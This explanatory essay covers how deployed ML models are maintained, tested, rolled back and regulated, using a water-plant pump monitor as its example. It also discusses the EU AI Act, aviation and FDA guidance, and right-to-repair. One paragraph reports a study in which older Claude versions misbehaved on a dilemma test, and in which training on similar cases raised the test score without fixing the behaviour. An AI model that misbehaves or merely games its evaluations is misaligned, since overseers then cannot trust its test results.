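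Saving the parameters may not be enough, because a developer who restores an old model on top of newer software may not get the old behaviour back. Adnan, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Issue Resolution for AI/ML Systems*, examined 100 closed issue reports and the related code changes from four open-source AI projects. They classed 64 of the issues as concerning machine-learning components, and 28 of those required changes outside the program's main code. Ten involved the set-up of the computers or automated tests, seven involved updates to other software, five involved the instructions given to a language model, three involved data, and three involved training settings. The projects mostly make tools for building models, so the proportions at a plant could be different.

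Aviation offers a useful standard for the live records. In 2024 EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, published a concept paper on approving machine learning in aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance. The agency asks for recordings detailed enough to establish when and how badly a system departed from its expected behaviour, and to reconstruct the inputs and outputs in order. The people entitled to the data should also get the tools to read it. A separate recorder can make the recordings, so a plant could add one to a monitor that has no memory of its own.

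### Noticing that a model is out of date

In its paper, EASA also asks designers to check that a model's inputs stay within the range and distribution it was built for. Pump 12 shows why a range check isn't enough. Suppose the training pumps ran at between 60°C and 90°C, but a normal pump's readings average 70°C, with a standard deviation of 2°C. A reading of 75°C is well inside the range. But the average of 25 independent readings has a standard deviation of 2/√25 = 0.4°C, so an average of 75°C would be more than twelve standard deviations too high. A distribution check would flag the pump, though it wouldn't identify the cause.

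Neither check can detect a change in what the readings mean. If a supplier starts selling bearings that fail at lower temperatures, the readings will look normal until the pumps seize. The plant can discover this only by comparing the monitor's outputs with what technicians find.

### How one change spreads beyond the model

A programmer can often rewrite one function in a conventional program without changing what it passes to the rest of the program. But retraining a model adjusts all its parameters together to fit the records, so any output may change.

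Other software may depend on a model's outputs. Suppose the waterworks has a stock program that orders a spare bearing whenever the monitor's probability exceeds 60%. Retraining the monitor raises the scores of several pumps from 55% to 65%. Both scores are above the alarm threshold of 50%, so comparing alarms shows no difference. But the stock program, though unchanged, now orders a bearing for each of these pumps. The developer should therefore list every program and person that uses the monitor's output, and compare the probabilities as well as the alarms.

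A repair also changes the data used in the next round of training. Technicians open the pumps that set off alarms and mostly leave the others alone. If the repaired monitor wrongly stops raising alarms on one group of pumps, nobody will inspect them, and the plant will get no new labels for them until one breaks down. Inspecting a few random pumps each month, regardless of the monitor's output, would catch some of these errors earlier.

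### A repair that doubles the errors

Suppose the developer tests the monitor on 10,050 past cases and finds 50 errors. She changes the model, and it now gets 40 of those 50 right but fails on 100 of the 10,000 cases it used to get right. If she retests only the original 50 errors, the repair will look 80% successful and she will miss the 100 new ones.

| | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
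| Original errors remaining | 50 | 10 |
| New errors | 0 | 100 |
| Total errors | 50 | 110 |
| Accuracy | 99.5% | 98.9% |

The repair could have spoiled at most 40 of the 10,000 correct cases, or 0.4%, without making the model less accurate overall. The more accurate a model already is, the smaller the share of its correct answers a repair can spoil before making it worse, because the model has fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to lose.

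If a repair breaks 1% of the cases that the model used to get right, a small test could easily miss the damage. If the developer reruns 100 of those cases, chosen at random, the chance that all of them are still right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. With 300 cases it falls to 5%.

The total number of errors can also mislead her. If the 40 corrected errors were missed failures and the 100 new ones are false alarms, the repair may be worth keeping. If a missed failure costs as much as 20 inspections, the plant saves the cost of 800 inspections and pays for 100. She should count the two kinds of error separately and find out what each one costs the plant.

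### Was it the repair or luck?

Random differences between training runs affect a model's errors as well as its heatmaps. Adnan and colleagues describe a problem in TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, where developers struggled to tell whether a correction had improved accuracy because repeated runs gave inconsistent results. In such cases, developers repeated the runs from different random starting points and compared the results statistically.

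The pump developer could do the same. Suppose five models trained on the uncorrected records each miss between four and nine failures in the test cases. One model trained on the corrected records might miss five, but that is within the same range, so the correction may have done nothing. If five models trained on the corrected records each miss between one and three, the correction has probably helped.

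Adnan and colleagues also found nine issues in which developers had trouble extending a correction to larger datasets or to training across several computers. Some corrections that worked in small experiments made predictions worse at full scale. A repair that clears pump 12's alarm therefore needs to be tested on all forty pumps.

*AI Maintenance* (Chen and Das, 2023) compares maintaining a model to maintaining a car. An inspector runs the model through a checklist, corrects what fails, and runs the same checklist again. The inspections continue as long as the model is in use, since a repaired model can break again. Repeating the same tests is a good way to find side effects, because any difference in the results comes from the change or from chance. But if the developer used those tests to design the repair, passing them is weak evidence that the original fault is gone.

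In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this problem in language models. They tried several kinds of training to stop older versions of the company's model, Claude, from misbehaving in a test of fictional dilemmas. Training on cases like those in the test improved the score on that test but not on separate audits. Training the model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas, a rather different task, cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on stories of AIs behaving well and on documents about how Anthropic wants Claude to act also helped.

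A pump monitor, like a language model, could pass a test without being properly repaired. If the developer adds a hundred slightly altered copies of pump 12's recording to the training data and labels them all healthy, the monitor will probably stop raising the false alarm for that pump. But it may have learned only to ignore the nearby compressor's hum at that pump, and could still raise a false alarm near a compressor that runs at a different speed. To find out, she needs to test it on recordings made near other compressors and not used in the repair, preferably chosen by a colleague.

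### A trial run and a way back

The plant can then run the new version beside the old one. Both receive the live readings, but only the old version's alarms reach the control room. Technicians inspect the pumps for which the two versions give different results, which uses their time much better than opening pumps at random.

Such a trial reveals false alarms faster than missed failures. If the waterworks averages six bearing failures a year, a month's trial has about a 60% chance of including none. The developer therefore also has to replay recordings of earlier failures through the new version.

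If the new version performs badly in service, the quickest remedy is to restore the old one. This works only if everything around the model matches the restored version. For example, restoring software that contains the 5°C correction for pump 12 would be a mistake if a technician had since replaced the sensor. The plant should also decide beforehand what would justify going back, such as one missed failure that the old version would have caught, and make sure that someone on the night shift can do it.

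Reverting to the earlier model also restores the old fault, so it only gives the repairer more time. But having that option makes a cautious repair much less risky, and using it requires no understanding of the model.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

A waterworks that can test and reverse a repair may still not be allowed to make it. Most duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems, which include safety components used in supplying water. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. The vendor is the provider if the waterworks bought its monitor, but the waterworks has both roles if it built the monitor itself.

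Whether the pump monitor is high-risk depends largely on its purpose. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarified the term "safety component" because the old definition risked covering too many systems. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks such as harm to health. The monitor might qualify if it is sold to keep drinking water safe, but might not if it is sold only to save money on bearings.

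The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as water supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

From then on, providers must supply instructions that deployers can understand. The European Commission's *Article 13* page gives the legal text. The instructions must include:

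- the accuracy to expect, and known circumstances that could reduce it
- where applicable, what the system can provide to explain its outputs
- changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance
- the measures that allow people to oversee the system
- necessary maintenance and how often to do it, including software updates
- where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the system's logs

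Article 14 of the Act requires that the people overseeing a system be able to do more than monitor it. They must be able to disregard or override its output, and to stop it.

These instructions would help the technician at pump 12. If they warned that the monitor was unreliable for bearings that normally run hot, she could suspect drift straight away. But the article is meant to let deployers interpret outputs and use them appropriately. It doesn't oblige the vendor to hand over parameters, training records or the means to retrain, and it requires information about the training data only "when appropriate".

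### When a repair makes the plant the provider

A deployer that makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system becomes its provider, according to the European Commission's *Article 25* page. The Act defines this as a change that the original provider didn't plan for in its assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. For a monitor that the waterworks bought, the rule might work out like this:

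| Change | Would the waterworks become the provider? |
|---|---|
| Fit an accurate temperature sensor of the specified type | No |
| Move the alarm threshold within limits set in the instructions | Probably not |
| Retrain in a way the vendor planned and assessed | Probably not |
| Retrain on the plant's own records without such a plan | Possibly, if accuracy or another requirement is affected |
| Let the monitor shut down pumps by itself | Probably, if the vendor assessed it only for giving warnings |

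The waterworks would then have to meet a provider's obligations, including technical documentation and an assessment that the system complies with the Act. That is a lot of work to correct a few labels, so the plant may well leave a known fault in place until the vendor fixes it.

The original vendor would no longer be the provider of that system, but it would have to help the new provider. After the 2026 amendment, this help includes adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing and validation. A vendor can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that its product must not be changed into a high-risk system, but that exception doesn't seem to fit a monitor that was already high-risk when the vendor sold it. Trade secrets remain protected, so the vendor and the new provider could still argue about how much the vendor must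 reveal.

A repairer gains the right to this help when she becomes the provider, but she needs to know the failure modes before she decides whether to change anything. The instructions may list some of them, and a plant would be wise to require the seller to disclose the rest in the purchase contract.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a policy paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, raises the concern that a company selling a low-risk system could have to support a customer who has turned it into a high-risk one. CERRE asks for clearer limits on these obligations. Clearer limits would also help plants, because technicians can tell little from the phrase "affects compliance" about which repairs are safe to make.

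### Explanations for investigators and for users in aviation

EASA's 2024 paper separates the explanations that help people examine a system from those that help people use it.

| | Development and investigation | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Developers, certifying authorities, safety investigators, maintenance staff who analyse what the system did | Pilots, air traffic controllers, maintenance engineers who use the system in their work |
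| Level of detail | Very detailed, including the model's inner function | Suited to the task and the time available |
| Purpose | Find errors, bias and the limits of the model, and help to correct it | Understand and anticipate what the system does, and build trust |

Maintenance workers may use a model or help to repair it. An engineer who uses a model to find cracks in an aircraft wing needs to know where to look and how confident the model is. If the model misses a crack, the engineer who investigates the error needs the model's inputs, outputs and perhaps its internal workings. A vendor that classes all technicians as users would leave the second engineer without enough information.

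EASA doesn't regard explanation as a replacement for testing. In its paper, EASA calls explainability impractical without prior confidence in a model's performance and intended behaviour. It also notes that an explanation warning of a malfunction won't increase the user's trust, although such an explanation may be the most valuable kind for a repairer.

The paper also specifies what to recheck when an approved model is used in new circumstances. If an airport adopts a model from another airport, the applicant has to recheck the data, labels and tests, but can keep many of the original design choices. After an update to the training software, the data can stay the same, but the training and its tests need rechecking. If only the computer that runs the model changes, the training results remain valid and the checks focus on the installed version. A waterworks could draw up a similar list, so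 that staff don't relabel 2,000 records after replacing a computer or treat a new type of pump as a minor update.

This guidance isn't binding. EASA has proposed detailed specifications in response to the AI Act, and in June 2026 it opened a consultation on an extended concept paper that covers more techniques and more automation. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) argued that the more people rely on a system, the more evidence it should require. An AI tool may need no formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs.

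By this principle, a repair that reduces the pump monitor's alarms deserves stricter tests than one that adds them. A technician checks an alarm by measuring the bearing, but nobody checks when there is no alarm. The plant then relies completely on the monitor, and these are the cases where a bad repair would do the most harm.

### Approving changes in advance

US law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve certain changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. Under the FDA's 2024 guidance for AI devices, the plan should describe the planned changes and the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess the changes' benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission, provided it keeps to the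 plan.

For example, the maker of a program that finds fractures in X-rays might plan to retrain it for each new type of scanner. It could promise to release a new version only if it misses no more fractures than the old one on a fixed set of images. Such a plan suits drift, which a manufacturer can foresee. It is less useful for a spurious cue that nobody expected, unless the plan covers the necessary retraining. The permission also belongs to the manufacturer, so a hospital technician who discovers a fault still has to report it and wait.

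The AI Act has a similar provision for changes that the provider planned and assessed at the start. Both sets of rules have to settle when a retrained model still counts as the approved one. In *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Ferrario (2025) proposes that an AI system remains the same if it performs the same technical function, has to meet the same trustworthiness criteria, and continues to meet them at a compatible level. By this test, a pump monitor with entirely new parameters could be the same system as before, while the small repair that raised the number of errors from 50 to 110 might produce a different one.

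That seems a better test for regulators to use than counting changed parameters, since a tiny edit can do far more damage than full retraining. But somebody has to decide which levels are compatible, and they will need the same site-specific test cases as a repairer.

A waterworks and its vendor could write a plan like the FDA's into their contract. They might agree that the vendor will retrain the monitor within a week of receiving corrected labels, that the new version must catch every failure the old one caught in the plant's own test cases, and that the two versions will run side by side for a month.

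### A right to repair AI

Some people think owners and users shouldn't need the vendor's permission. Rumman Chowdhury's TED talk *Your right to repair AI systems* (2024) begins with farmers who fought for the right to repair their own AI-powered tractors. Chowdhury, a cofounder of Humane Intelligence, proposes that everyone be able to report problems with AI systems, patch them, or even retrain them for their own purposes.

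The proposal extends the established right-to-repair movement. Faegre Drinker's *Unlocking the Right to Repair* (2026) counts 13 US states that had enacted some kind of right-to-repair law by July 2026. The laws differ widely in the products they cover and the exemptions they allow. Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the Right to Repair Landscape in 2026* (2026) reports that legislators have introduced such bills in all 50 states. Two federal bills, one for digital electronics and one for motor vehicles, would require manufacturers to give owners and independent repairers the necessary parts, tools, diagnostic software and documentation.

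A trained model has no spare parts, so a right to repair it would have to be a right to some kind of access. The possible kinds differ a great deal in what they would let the waterworks do and what they would cost the vendor:

| Access for the plant | Repair it allows | What the vendor gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Report an error and receive an answer | None without the vendor | Staff time |
| Run the model on readings the plant enters | Telling a bad sensor from a model fault | Outputs that could help someone copy a simple model |
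| Send corrected records for the vendor to retrain on | Correcting labels, adapting to new pumps | Computing time and some control over releases |
| Receive the parameters, code and training records | Any repair, including direct edits | Most of what makes the product valuable |

Opponents of right-to-repair laws object first that they are unsafe. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that owners often use access to a machine's software to disable its safeguards. It cites a 2019 survey in which a third of 770 equipment dealers had serviced illegally modified machines, and nearly half of the modifications impaired the emissions controls. The survey came from the dealers' association, whose members compete with independent repairers, and it doesn't show how many machines had been modified by their owners. The institute also warns that opening up software makes equipment easier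 to hack. US road-safety regulators raised the same objection to a Massachusetts law on remote access to vehicle data, and called crashes a foreseeable result.

*Fighting for the Right to Repair*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes the Federal Trade Commission's reply that there is "scant evidence" for such claims by manufacturers. But the commission was looking at the repair of ordinary products, and retraining a model carries an additional risk. A badly retrained monitor can miss failures on all forty pumps without looking broken, while a badly fitted bearing damages only one. This risk is a good reason to require tests and a way to undo the change. It is a weaker reason to let only the vendor make repairs, since the vendor's changes can have the same side effects and the vendor may know less about the plant.

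The objection about trade secrets is stronger. Faegre Drinker notes that the commission accepted that intellectual property matters, though it found many other justifications less persuasive. Gomulkiewicz (2023), a legal scholar, points out that repairing software may infringe a copyright holder's right to control adapted versions, as well as patents and trade secrets. A model's training records may also belong to the vendor's other customers, who never agreed to share them with a waterworks.

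However, secrecy and repair aren't always incompatible. In *Trade Secrecy and the Government's Right To Repair*, Rowe and Kearby study the US military's difficulty in getting repair information from its contractors. They blame a failure to use the existing legal means of managed disclosure, not an unavoidable conflict. A vendor could let a repairer run the model on entered readings and send in corrected records without revealing the parameters. Together, these two forms of access would cover all four of pump 12's possible faults, as long as the vendor was willing to retrain.

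Cato also reports that, in 2021, a John Deere executive said customers could already make 98% of repairs to the company's equipment and that the other 2% involved software. That exception may be tolerable for a tractor, but the pump monitor needs its software repaired.

Open-source software avoids the problem of permission, and Gomulkiewicz regards the long debate about open source as a debate about software repair. If the waterworks used an open-source model, the developer there could retrain or edit the monitor without asking anyone for the code. But she might get no help from the model's supplier, because the AI Act exempts suppliers of most free and open-source components from having to reach an agreement with a high-risk system's provider about what information and technical help they will give.
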